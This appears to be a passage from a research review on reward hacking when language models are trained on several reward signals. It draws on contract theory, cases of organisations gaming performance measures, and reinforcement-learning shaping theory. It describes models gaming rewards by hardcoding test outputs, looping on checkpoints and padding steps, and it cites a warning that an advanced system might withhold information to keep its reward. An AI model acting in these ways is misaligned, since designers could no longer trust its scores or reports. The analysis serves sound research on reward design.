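The worker in a contract model knows every available exploit from the start, but a trained model has to find them by chance. Suppose it makes sixteen attempts at each of 1,000 problems. An exploit with a chance of one in 10,000 per attempt turns up 1.6 times on average, and one with a chance of one in a million turns up 0.016 times. Once the model finds an exploit, training makes it more common, so gaming is hard before discovery and easy afterwards. A signal that looks safe in a short run may therefore fail in a longer one, or with a more capable model that is more likely to try the exploit.

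Once found, many exploits also don't get harder with use, whereas the linear model assumes that each extra unit of an action is harder than the last. A memorised answer is as easy to print the thousandth time as the first. If no action gets harder with use and total effort is fixed, all the effort goes into whichever action earns most per unit. In the two-part job, let the outcome have weight $w$ and each local measure weight $v$. A unit of real work raises the outcome and one local measure, so it earns $w+v$. A unit of the outcome fake earns $wm$ and a unit of a local fake earns $vk$, where $m$ and $k$ are their strengths compared with real work.

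With equal weights, the model does only real work as long as every fake is less than twice as strong as work. If one is more than twice as strong, the model only fakes. With the outcome alone, or the local measures alone, the model switches to faking as soon as a fake is stronger than work. So mixing measures with separate fakes still helps, but the protection now fails suddenly rather than gradually. A single trick that raised all three measures by as much as real work raises each of them would earn $w+2v$, which is more than real work earns.

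The designer may not know $m$ or $k$, or that the trick exists. This is the main reservation in Carlier and Davidson's *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020). Most contract models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out the accidents that worry AI researchers. Some models do include an unaware principal, but their conclusions tend to follow directly from what they assume the principal has missed. Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers. They add that a small change in a model's assumptions can completely alter the best contract. Contract theory can therefore show what follows if a step grader is easy to exploit, but designers have to find out by other means whether it is.

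Designers can change a reward more easily than employers can change a contract. An employer usually has to pay the employee to agree to the change, whereas a designer can inspect the model's attempts, rewrite the reward and restart from an earlier copy of the model. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this planned revision as the counterpart of renegotiation. They caution that a more advanced system, if it expected the revision, might withhold information to keep its current reward.

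### Rewards that leave something out

Contracts are incomplete because their writers can't foresee every circumstance, drafting is costly, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each of these causes to a reason why rewards are misspecified. For example, a quality that no known technique can teach a model to pursue corresponds to a fact that no court can verify. They conclude that misspecification is routine and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward.

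A self-driving car's speed is easier to reward than its cooperation with other drivers, so strongly rewarding speed may make the car less cooperative. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about the contractor and suggest rewarding speed less than would otherwise be ideal. They also suggest that the best incomplete reward sometimes leaves out an easily measured outcome altogether.

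Their other suggestion is to add broader signals. For example, a system that tags photographs for a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size, its advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. An offensive tag could reduce all three rewards, so these signals may catch problems that nobody thought to include in the tagging reward. But they are only loosely connected to any single tag, which makes credit assignment harder. Adding signals to cover more of the designer's aim therefore doesn't necessarily mean making them more local.

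Law and custom also fill gaps in human contracts. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can consult such outside norms. Language models have presumably learned many of these norms from human writing, so they are probably closer to the worker than the robot is, but a reward can still train a model to disregard them.

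The harm from omitting something from a reward depends on what the system can do to the thing omitted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world, a reward that covers only $J$ of them, and limited resources that force trade-offs. Its example is a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

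The best result is 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the reward is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, the system ends up with about 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. Rewarding one attribute would give 10, and rewarding three equally would give 17.3. Rewarding more attributes helps here, but the example assumes equal weights and scores that nobody can fake. Since the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimising the two-attribute reward first raises the total and then lowers it below its starting value.

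Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising any fixed incomplete reward eventually takes the total below any given level if two conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition matters for deciding what to score. There is a limit to how unreadable code can get, so omitting a readability score does limited harm, whereas damage to a user's data could be far more serious.

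The paper proposes two remedies. One is to stop the system from affecting the omitted attributes at all, which is difficult when nobody can list them. The other is to keep revising the reward so that it covers the attributes where improvement currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. Revising works if the system changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and if it lowers an unrewarded attribute only in order to raise a rewarded one. Without the second assumption, the best guarantee comes from switching the system off immediately. When both assumptions hold, a short list of signals that changes during training can do better than a longer list fixed at the start.

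### Three qualities and one budget

Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) is the most direct application of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. It has five axioms: the quality of a task's output has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the trained model responds to the evaluation, the trained model's resources are finite, and interacting pairs of tools add their own dimensions of quality.

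The model divides an effort budget among the qualities as if it were maximising a blend of the reward and the designer's aim. In that blend, quality $i$ has the effective weight

$$\tilde w_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is its value to the designer and $r_i$ is its weight in the reward, which is zero if the evaluation doesn't cover it. The alignment gap $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's aim that the model has internalised. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing how the model behaves with and without evaluation.

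They prove that the model never puts more than the ideal effort into an unevaluated quality, and that the result is always worth less than the ideal. The proof assumes that measured qualities can't be faked, so the only way to raise a readability score is to write more readable code. Only some conjectures at the end of the paper consider a model that degrades the evaluation itself. The theorem therefore covers neglect but not any faking that a new signal might make possible.

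A new signal can do harm even without fakes. In a simple example, the designer values three qualities equally, at 1 each. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the alignment gap is one half, and the effort budget is 1. Each quality then gets effort in proportion to the square of its effective weight. If the reward covers only the first quality, at weight 1, the effective weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total value is the sum of these weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, or $2/\sqrt{1.5} = 1.633$.

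| Reward weights | Effort on each quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.732 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 1.633 |
| 1, 2/3, 0 | 0.514, 0.357, 0.129 | 1.673 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.444, 0.444, 0.111 | 1.667 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 0.190, 0.762, 0.048 | 1.528 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.732 |

Rewarding the second quality helps at any weight below 1.6, most of all at two thirds, and does harm above 1.6. At a weight of 3, the model spends three quarters of its budget on that quality. The signal is perfectly accurate at every weight, so whether it helps depends only on the weight.

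The first row shows a limit of the framework. With no reward, the total is already the best possible, because the model always spends its whole budget and would divide it according to the designer's values. A reward can only distort that division. In practice, developers use rewards because models can't yet do the task well, and the framework leaves out the improvement in ability that rewards can bring.

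Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde w_i/w_i$, to predict before deployment which qualities a model will overdo or neglect. If the reward comes from a neural network, the designer can compute the reward's sensitivity to each quality directly. If human raters had trouble telling a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, for example, the index would be high for user satisfaction and the model would become sycophantic. When all qualities respond to effort in the same way and matter equally, the index ranks them correctly by effort. The paper is wrong to claim, however, that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort. In the third row of the table, the second quality has an index of 0.833 but gets more than its ideal third of the budget.

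Wang and Huang argue that evaluation covers a shrinking share of quality as a model gains tools. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred bring at least 5,050. A team that added five checks per tool could cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Coverage therefore tends to zero unless evaluation effort grows with the square of the number of tools. This step is sound given the axioms, but Wang and Huang also conclude that hacking becomes more severe "without bound", which doesn't follow from falling coverage alone. With a hundred equally valued qualities and only one rewarded, at weight 1 and with the same alignment gap, the model achieves 9.95 out of 10, a loss of 0.5%, compared with 5.7% when the reward covered one quality out of three. For losses to grow, something else would have to change, such as the weight on the rewarded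 qualities. Wang and Huang suggest testing the idea by giving the same base model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates.

They also argue that a single overall score counts as one dimension of evaluation, however sophisticated the grader. By that standard, a rubric summed into one reward would also count as one dimension, although their formula counts each criterion separately. The formula determines the effort in the table, where the sum can serve the designer well or badly depending on its weights.

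### Paying for inputs and hiding the weights

A step score resembles paying an agent for inputs, meaning what it does, and an outcome reward resembles paying it for output. *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (Raith, 2008) compares the two when the agent knows more than the principal about what different actions will lead to. Paying for inputs minimises the agent's income risk, but paying for output is needed to encourage the agent to use that knowledge well. It is generally best to do both.

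Half of this argument carries over. A model may know, or discover during training, a better method that its step grader doesn't recognise, and training on step scores alone would then remove that method. The other half rests on income risk, which is irrelevant to a learner that maximises average reward. For such a learner, mixing in step scores needs a different justification, such as faster credit assignment or steps that are harder to fake than the result.

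One proposal for making measures harder to game, which also depends on risk, is to hide how much each one counts. Critics of the published performance indicators for English hospitals have recommended more randomness in assessment, by analogy with exams whose questions students can't predict. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier, while the employer doesn't. The employer wants both done, but they show that no menu of published linear contracts can get the worker to work on both whichever task the worker finds easier. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task gets the higher rate of pay.

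In the simplest version, the employer pays a rate $b$ on the task that the coin selects and nothing on the other. Let the harder task cost the worker $c$ times as much effort as the easier one, and let $r$ be the worker's aversion to risk. If the worker does some of both, the amounts $e_1$ (easier) and $e_2$ (harder) satisfy

$$e_1 + c\,e_2 = \frac{b}{1+c}, \qquad e_1 - e_2 = \frac{\ln c}{r\,b}.$$

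With $c = 1.25$ and $b = 2.25$, a worker with $r = 1$ does 0.50 units of the easier task and 0.40 of the harder one to insure against the coin toss. A worker with $r = 0.1$ does 0.995 units of the easier task and 0.004 of the harder one. A risk-neutral worker does 1.125 units of the easier task and none of the harder one, the same as if the employer had published a rate of $b/2$ for each task.

A learner that maximises average reward is like the risk-neutral worker. Its average reward under randomly drawn weights equals its reward under the average weights, so the uncertainty gives it no reason to balance its efforts. GRPO complicates this slightly because it rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If the designer scores each group on one signal chosen at random, the rescaling gives equal influence to every signal that varies within the group, much as Liu and colleagues do by rescaling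 signals separately. This could change what the model learns, but the change would come from the rescaling and not from the model trying to reduce risk.

Designers also need the coin toss less. Ederer and colleagues consider only simple linear pay because complicated contracts are hard for people to understand. They acknowledge that a published nonlinear contract could give the worker the same incentives at lower cost to the employer. A training algorithm doesn't need to understand the reward, so a designer can base it on the lower of two scores. A risk-neutral model then has to raise both scores, though it may still do so by gaming them.

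Hiding the tests themselves can prevent gaming whatever the model's attitude to risk. If the designer draws new inputs for the grid problem at every attempt, a program that stores the old outputs fails on them.

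## What happened when organisations paid by several measures

In the contract models, an extra measure helps if the tricks that raise it differ from those that raise the others, and if it has the right weight. Governments and firms have paid by several measures for decades, which allows some check on this prediction, but no study discussed here varies the number of measures while holding everything else constant. Most compare behaviour before and after a reform, or compare organisations that had more to gain from gaming with others that had less.

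### A job-training programme that kept changing its measures

The US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded more than 620 local centres that trained poor people for work. It aimed to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have earned without training. Measuring that gain is expensive. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, cite an experiment at just 16 centres that took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate. The Department of Labor instead scored centres mainly on whether trainees had jobs, and at what wage, on the day they officially left the programme.

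*The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes seven federal measures used in 1987. Four covered adults: the employment rate on leaving, the same rate among welfare recipients, the average wage of those with jobs, and the cost per person in work. The other three were similar measures for young people. States could add their own measures and decided how scores determined awards. Indiana paid only centres that met every standard, while Iowa paid for each standard separately. Awards averaged 7% of a centre's budget.

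Under the previous programme, some centres had kept people enrolled for two or three years after last contact, because an unemployed trainee who had not officially left did not count as a failure. The department therefore told JTPA centres to remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days. Centres then used the 90 days to choose when to record an exit. If a trainee had a job when training ended, the centre usually recorded the exit at once, before the trainee could lose the job. Otherwise it waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) report in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that this choice of date raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

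Centres also timed exits around the end of the financial year, when the count started again. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 64%. It has recorded 200 exits, 130 of them into work, and has 20 unemployed people still on its books. Recording all 20 would cut its rate from 65% to 59% and lose the award, so it records three and carries 17 into the next year. A centre with only 120 successes has already missed the standard, so it records all 20 now to keep them out of next year's count. One with 145 successes can record all 20 and still meet the standard. The real centres followed this pattern, recording the exits of unemployed trainees sooner when they were far above or far below their standard.

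This timing seems to have made training less effective as well as distorting the figures. Centres that did more of it produced smaller earnings gains, and people who trained in June, the last month of the financial year, gained less than others. Heckman and colleagues take this as evidence that timing exits diverted staff from training. Badly run centres might both game more and train worse. That could explain the first finding, but it would explain the June result less easily.

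Having several measures gave little protection because one trick, choosing the exit date, worked on most of them. It raised the employment rates and, since a centre's budget was fixed, reduced the cost per person in work. Centres also adapted it to the wage measure. Among trainees who changed jobs within the 90 days, those whose second job paid less were more likely to have exited during the first.

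Around 1990, the department began replacing these snapshots with follow-up measures of employment and earnings in the 13 weeks after exit. This made the exit date matter less, but it gave centres a new date to aim at. In a 1994 telephone survey by Courty and Marschke, nine of the eleven managers who answered said staff now monitored trainees until the follow-up period ended. One centre called them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, or pressed employers to keep people on. All said contact stopped after the third month. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, so it wasn't necessarily all gaming. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring on a random date within a long window, so that centres can't prepare for a particular day. For a centre that maximises its average score, this would be the same as scoring employment across the whole window.

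The department also dropped the cost measure, because officials believed it favoured quick job placements over longer training. A 2002 study by Marschke, which Heckman and colleagues summarise, suggests this was a mistake. The follow-up measures seemed to encourage training that raised long-term earnings. But without the cost measure, centres offered more vocational classes, which cost the most and raised earnings the least, and this offset the benefit. The cost measure had apparently been correcting a fault in the others, so removing it made the results worse. However, the two reforms came at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the cost measure may also have encouraged centres to cut courses short.

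States added measures to block other kinds of gaming. Since the federal measures were mostly averages, a centre could score well by enrolling only people who would find work anyway, or by leaving part of its budget unspent. In 1988, nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke studied rewarded centres for enrolling groups such as school dropouts, and Mississippi rewarded those that spent at least 85% of their budgets. JTPA's successor, which began in 2000, added surveys of trainees and employers and compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme. That comparison is flawed because earnings tend to dip just before people seek training and would probably recover without it.

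The JTPA scores were still not a good guide to what training achieved. An earlier paper by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the short-run measures were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-run effects. It also found that selecting easy cases had little effect on efficiency, whether good or bad. In a 2004 review, Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith conclude that the standards did little to improve the programme's effect on jobs and earnings, but did lead to attempts to game them. Combining measures into one score did not solve the problem in Job Corps, another federal training programme. The Department of Labor (2011) recounts a national study that found no association between the centres' overall performance scores and their measured effects on trainees.

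### A test that compares a measure before and after it counts

Researchers can rarely observe gaming directly. In *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) instead estimate how closely a measure tracks the organisation's true goal before and after it is tied to rewards. If the association weakens, they infer that the reward is distorting behaviour. Baker's example of school tests, which are informative until teachers' pay depends on them, follows the same logic.

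Suppose a centre's score equals its true effect on earnings plus whatever it gains by gaming. Without gaming, the correlation between score and effect is 1. If the gain from gaming varies between centres as much as the true effect does, and is unrelated to it, the correlation falls to 0.71. It falls further if the least effective centres gain the most from gaming.

Courty and Marschke applied the test to the introduction of the JTPA follow-up measures and found some evidence of distortion. The test detects both gaming and neglect of unmeasured work, but it doesn't measure how much harm either does. It would miss gaming that raised every centre's score by the same amount, because that leaves the correlation unchanged. It could also wrongly indicate distortion if something else, such as the job market, changed when the measure was introduced. Courty and Marschke conclude in their 2003 paper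 that the only way to identify a good measure is to try it out, because a good correlation may not last once pay depends on the measure.

### 146 indicators for family doctors

JTPA mostly scored results. The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which the UK's National Health Service introduced for family doctors in 2004, is closer to a system of local signals because many of its indicators reward a single step of care, such as recording a patient's blood pressure. In *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008) count 146 indicators worth up to 1,050 points, and explain that the large number was partly meant to stop doctors from diverting effort from other valuable work. An average practice of four doctors could earn about £130,000 from the QOF in 2005/6.

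Sixty-five of the clinical indicators were ratios. One was worth up to 19 points for controlling blood pressure in patients with heart disease. A practice started earning points when it had controlled blood pressure in 25% of eligible patients and earned the maximum at 70%. To avoid rewarding harmful treatment, the scheme let doctors exclude patients on nine grounds, including terminal illness and failure to respond to three invitations. Suppose a practice has 100 eligible patients and controls blood pressure in 63 of them, which earns about 16 points. If it excludes ten of the other 37, the ratio becomes 63 out of 90, or 70%, and the practice earns all 19 points without improving any patient's health.

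Excluding patients raises a practice's income only while it is below the upper threshold, so Gravelle and colleagues compared indicators on which 916 Scottish practices had missed the threshold in the first year with those on which they had passed it. They adjusted for many characteristics of the practices and their patients. Where practices had missed the threshold, they excluded 8.55% of patients in the second year, against an estimated 7.25% without the incentive. The paper's abstract gives a smaller excess of 0.87% of patients. The pattern appeared in 60 of the 65 indicators, was statistically significant in 36, and also held between indicators within the same practice. In the journal version, Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2010) again find that differences in exclusions between and within practices suggest gaming.

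Some of the difference may come from legitimate exclusions. If a practice's asthma patients rarely turn up, it could miss the asthma threshold one year and have good reason to exclude those patients the next. Even if all of the difference was gaming, the larger estimate amounts to 13 patients in every 1,000, in the quarter of cases where practices had missed the threshold. The 146 indicators therefore didn't prevent gaming, but the amount this method detects is small. It isn't possible to say whether fewer indicators would have led to more gaming, because the scheme covered the whole country and raised doctors' incomes by about 25% at the same time.

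Practices earned an average of over 90% of the points for rewarded care in the first year and 97.5% in the second. The Department of Health had forecast 75% for the first year. But care had been improving since the late 1990s, and Gravelle and colleagues conclude only tentatively that the payments may have raised some rewarded activities above that trend.

Removing indicators gives clearer evidence that the payments affected behaviour. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (2024) examines checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use among people with serious mental illness. Uptake immediately fell when these checks left the scheme and rose when they returned. Care can therefore suffer when payment for it stops, even if many other indicators remain. In Tower Hamlets in London, 29 of 36 practices left the QOF for a local scheme that promoted more holistic care. *Opting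 out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) found a small but statistically significant reduction in their QOF performance. QOF data alone can't show whether the patients were worse off.

The weights were also far from those the theory requires. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* (2012) compared the payments for 28 clinical indicators with the likely benefit to patients, in lives saved and years of healthy life, and found no relationship. The theoretical result that an extra measure can't hurt therefore doesn't apply to the QOF.

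### Shifting rewards between tasks

Brickley and Zimmerman (2001) studied a business school that gave teaching more weight when it evaluated academics. Teaching improved and research output fell. The school could measure both activities, so the academics were responding to the relative weights, not neglecting work that nobody could observe. This need not have involved gaming, since the school had asked for better teaching.

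Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka came closer to a controlled test in Chinese factories, where they offered workers a bonus for quantity but not for quality. Workers on a flat wage produced much more, but quality fell sharply. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced slightly more, with no loss of quality. The results support the theory about neglected tasks, but the experiment varied only whether quantity carried a bonus, so it doesn't show what adding a second or third measure would do.

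Heckman and colleagues review other studies with similar results. When Chicago's schools became accountable for test results in 1996–97, scores in reading and mathematics rose sharply, but teachers moved effort away from science and social studies. They also placed more pupils in special education and made more repeat a year. Jobcentre Plus, a British employment agency, tried team bonuses based on five targets. The bonuses affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the less precise measures of quality. Adding a quality target may therefore achieve little if staff can't easily show that they have met it. Car dealerships seem to anticipate such problems. They give less weight to measures that distort managers' behaviour, choose measures that complement each other, and add bonuses based on a superior's judgement.

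### Why people did not game more

The amount of gaming in these studies is a poor guide to what a trained model would do, because people have reasons to hold back. Scottish practices that had passed a threshold could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income, and Gravelle and colleagues attribute the extra treatment to partial altruism. JTPA managers could also gain professional recognition from a good score, and critics could attack a bad one. These pressures encourage managers to seek high scores but make it risky to be caught faking them.

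Doctors seem to have been more reluctant to game when it would directly harm a patient. Earlier British schemes paid them for screening or vaccinating a set percentage of the people on their lists, with no exclusions allowed. Doctors could shrink the denominator only by removing people from the practice. They recognised this incentive, but there were few documented cases of them acting on it. The QOF let a practice exclude someone from one indicator and keep them as a patient, and exclusions then rose where they increased the practice's income.

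## What reinforcement learning theory says about adding local rewards

A learning algorithm has nothing like the doctors' reluctance, because it reinforces whatever scores most. Suppose an agent has 100 moves to complete a course. It earns 10 points for finishing, which ends the run, and 1 point each time it touches a checkpoint, including one it has touched before. If it touches three checkpoints on its way to the finish, it earns 13 points. If it circles a single checkpoint, touching it every four moves, it earns 25 and never finishes, much like the racing boat. The designer added the checkpoint rewards to guide the agent to the finish, but the agent scores higher by circling a checkpoint than by heading straight there.

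Lowering the checkpoint reward helps only if the run is short enough. At 0.4 per checkpoint, finishing earns 11.2 and circling earns 10, but if the agent has 1,000 moves, circling earns 100.

### A local reward that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of local reward that avoids this problem at any weight. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, and a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns the extra reward

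$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each move of delay. Over a run of $T$ moves, every state between the first and the last contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero whenever a run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which the agent cannot affect. Every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

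On the course, let $\gamma = 1$ and let $\Phi$ be the number of checkpoints between the start and the agent's current position. An agent that finishes gains 3 for passing three checkpoints and loses 3 on the final move, when the potential drops to zero. These cancel, so finishing earns 10 in total. An agent that circles the first checkpoint gains 1 each time it passes forwards and loses 1 each time it comes back, for a total of 0.

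The factor $\gamma$ in the formula matters when later rewards are discounted. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the designer omits the factor, so the added reward is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If $\Phi$ is 0 before a checkpoint and 1 after it, stepping forward adds 1, and stepping back on the next move subtracts 1, discounted to 0.9. The agent gains 0.1 from each such pair of moves and can repeat them. With the factor included, stepping forward adds only 0.9, so the gain and the loss cancel.

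Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make the best policy worse in some task unless the designer knows more about the task. They trace well-known "bugs" in shaping to rewards outside this form. But if each of three checkpoints gave a reward of 1 only once, an agent that never finished could earn at most 3, less than the 10 for finishing. A designer who knew the course would know this reward was safe there, even though it doesn't have the required form.

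### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that, for several common algorithms, an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra reward but starts with the potential as its estimate of how good each state is. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while one that rates dead ends highly sends the agent into them until experience corrects its estimates.

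The guarantee also applies to any exploit in the outcome reward. If hardcoding a test suite's expected outputs earns full marks, it remains an optimal policy after the designer adds potential-based rewards.

For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so it never loops back to an earlier state. The protection then comes entirely from setting the potential to the same value at the end of every response. If a designer rewarded each increase in "number of useful remarks so far" but forgot to subtract the total at the end, the model would earn more reward by making more of those remarks.

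With that end value and $\gamma = 1$, which Yang and colleagues describe as the common choice for language models, the extra rewards add the same constant to the total reward of every response to a given prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so if it uses one total per response, the constant cancels and the shaping has no effect. The shaping can affect learning only if the algorithm credits steps separately.

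Most step scores don't have the required form. If a step grader gives every sound step about 0.9, the reward totals 4.5 for a proof in five steps and 9 for the same proof in ten. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum would remove that incentive to pad. Another remedy is to have the grader rate the whole partial solution, reward only the change in that rating, and fix the final rating at zero. Since $\Phi$ can be any function, this leaves the best policy unchanged even if the grader is easy to fool.

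Rescaling can break the cancellation again. The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step scores in a group before adding them up. Suppose two attempts both raise the potential from 0 to 1, one in two steps of 0.5 and the other in four steps of 0.25. The six scores have an average of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.118. After normalisation, the shorter attempt's steps score 1.41 each and the longer one's −0.71 each, so the totals are 2.83 and −2.83 for the same progress. If the average step score in a group is negative, the bias reverses: a step that changes nothing gets a positive score, so padding an attempt with such steps raises its total.

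### Why almost every reward is hackable

Potential-based rewards preserve the outcome reward's ranking of policies, but that ranking may be wrong. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. When policies may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

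In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Adding a reward of 1 for the bedroom removes all such reversals among policies that either clean a room or don't.

However, that depends on the weights. If a reward covers all three rooms but gives 5 for the attic and 1 for each of the others, the attic again counts for more than the other two rooms together, so the reward has the same flaw as one that covers the attic alone.

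When policies can be random, even the reward that seemed safe can rank a worse policy above a better one. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns only 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Suppose a policy can choose at random between two plans at the start, and two rewards agree on which policies are best and worst. Under each reward, any other policy then scores the same as some mixture of the best and worst. If a policy scores the same as a mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under one reward, and a 40% chance under the other, then a 50% mixture is worse than that policy on the first reward and better on the second. To avoid all such reversals, every policy must score the same as the same mixture under both rewards, so both rank all policies alike. Skalse and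 colleagues extend this result to policies that choose at random at each step, and show that it holds even among nearly optimal policies.

The theorem therefore applies to both outcome rewards and local signals. Adding potential-based rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the combined reward is exactly as hackable as the outcome reward alone. Adding any other local signal can remove some reversals and create others, and the theorem doesn't establish how many of each there are or which do more harm.

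Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it treats a policy with a low reward and a high true value as being as bad as one with a high reward and a low true value, although training for a high reward is unlikely to produce the first kind. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. For any finite set of policies, there is always a reward that differs from the true one and still avoids reversals, so they suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

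Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a more practical test. They start from a base policy, such as a typical human driver, and require the stand-in reward to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the stand-in leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. It is possible to pass this test, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards do.

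This definition also counts losses, which the stricter one ignores. If the base policy completes the course half the time, its average true reward is 5, and training the agent to circle a checkpoint lowers that to 0. But the definition misses gaming by a model whose true reward was already zero. If a model could solve none of the problems before training and then learns to store the expected outputs, its true reward stays at zero, so the definition doesn't count this as hacking.

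### Paying for progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use the idea of a potential to design step rewards for mathematical reasoning. They argue that a step should be rewarded for how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, rather than for being correct, the usual criterion, because a model may need trivial or even mistaken steps on its way to an answer. They estimate this chance by having a model called the prover complete the solution many times from the same point.

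Suppose the prover's chance of success is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.4 after the second and 1 after the third, which gives the right answer. The steps earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, for a total of 0.8. If the third step had given a wrong answer, it would have earned −0.4, for a total of −0.2. In general, the total is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the starting chance. Progress rewards therefore have the potential-based form except at the end, where the potential equals the outcome instead of zero. Adding all of them to the outcome reward only makes success count for more, so a model can't raise its total by taking pointless steps.

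Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove this for any prover, good or bad. They also construct a task in which rewarding the chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, produces a policy that falls at least one third short of the best.

A small example with two routes produces the same gap. The first route succeeds two times in three whatever the model does next. The second always succeeds if the model takes the right second step, but the prover always takes the wrong one. If the reward after each step is the prover's chance of success from that point, the first route earns 2/3 twice, or 1.33 in total, while the second earns 0 and then 1, so the model learns the worse route. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, and the chance starts at 2/3, the first route earns 0 and the second earns −0.67 + 1 = 0.33.

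Setlur and colleagues saw a related failure in training. When they rewarded steps by the prover's chance of success, the model learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". On a question about how many ways a club of 25 members can choose a committee of four, it restated the question, wrote down the right formula and answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. A capable prover could still solve the problem after the empty first step, so that step earned a high score, whereas under progress rewards it earns about zero. The two rewards would lead to the same update if the algorithm could score every possible next step at once, because a bonus that every step receives cancels out. In practice, the algorithm samples a few steps and reinforces those with high scores, including the empty ones.

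Not every prover makes progress rewards useful. If the prover is the model in training, progress rewards lead to the same update as the outcome reward, since standard algorithms already estimate how much each step helped. A very weak or very strong prover doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, because it fails or succeeds regardless of which step it continues from.

Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that makes $K$ attempts with the original model and succeeds if any is right. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is $q$, the prover's is $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose the model's chance is 0.05 after one step and 0.15 after another. With four attempts, the prover's chances are 0.19 and 0.48, which separates the steps much more clearly. With a hundred attempts, they are 0.994 and almost exactly 1, so the difference nearly disappears.

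In experiments with Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, adding progress rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% and made training about six times as sample-efficient. The researchers measured accuracy by checking final answers, so the models didn't achieve these gains merely by gaming the progress estimator.

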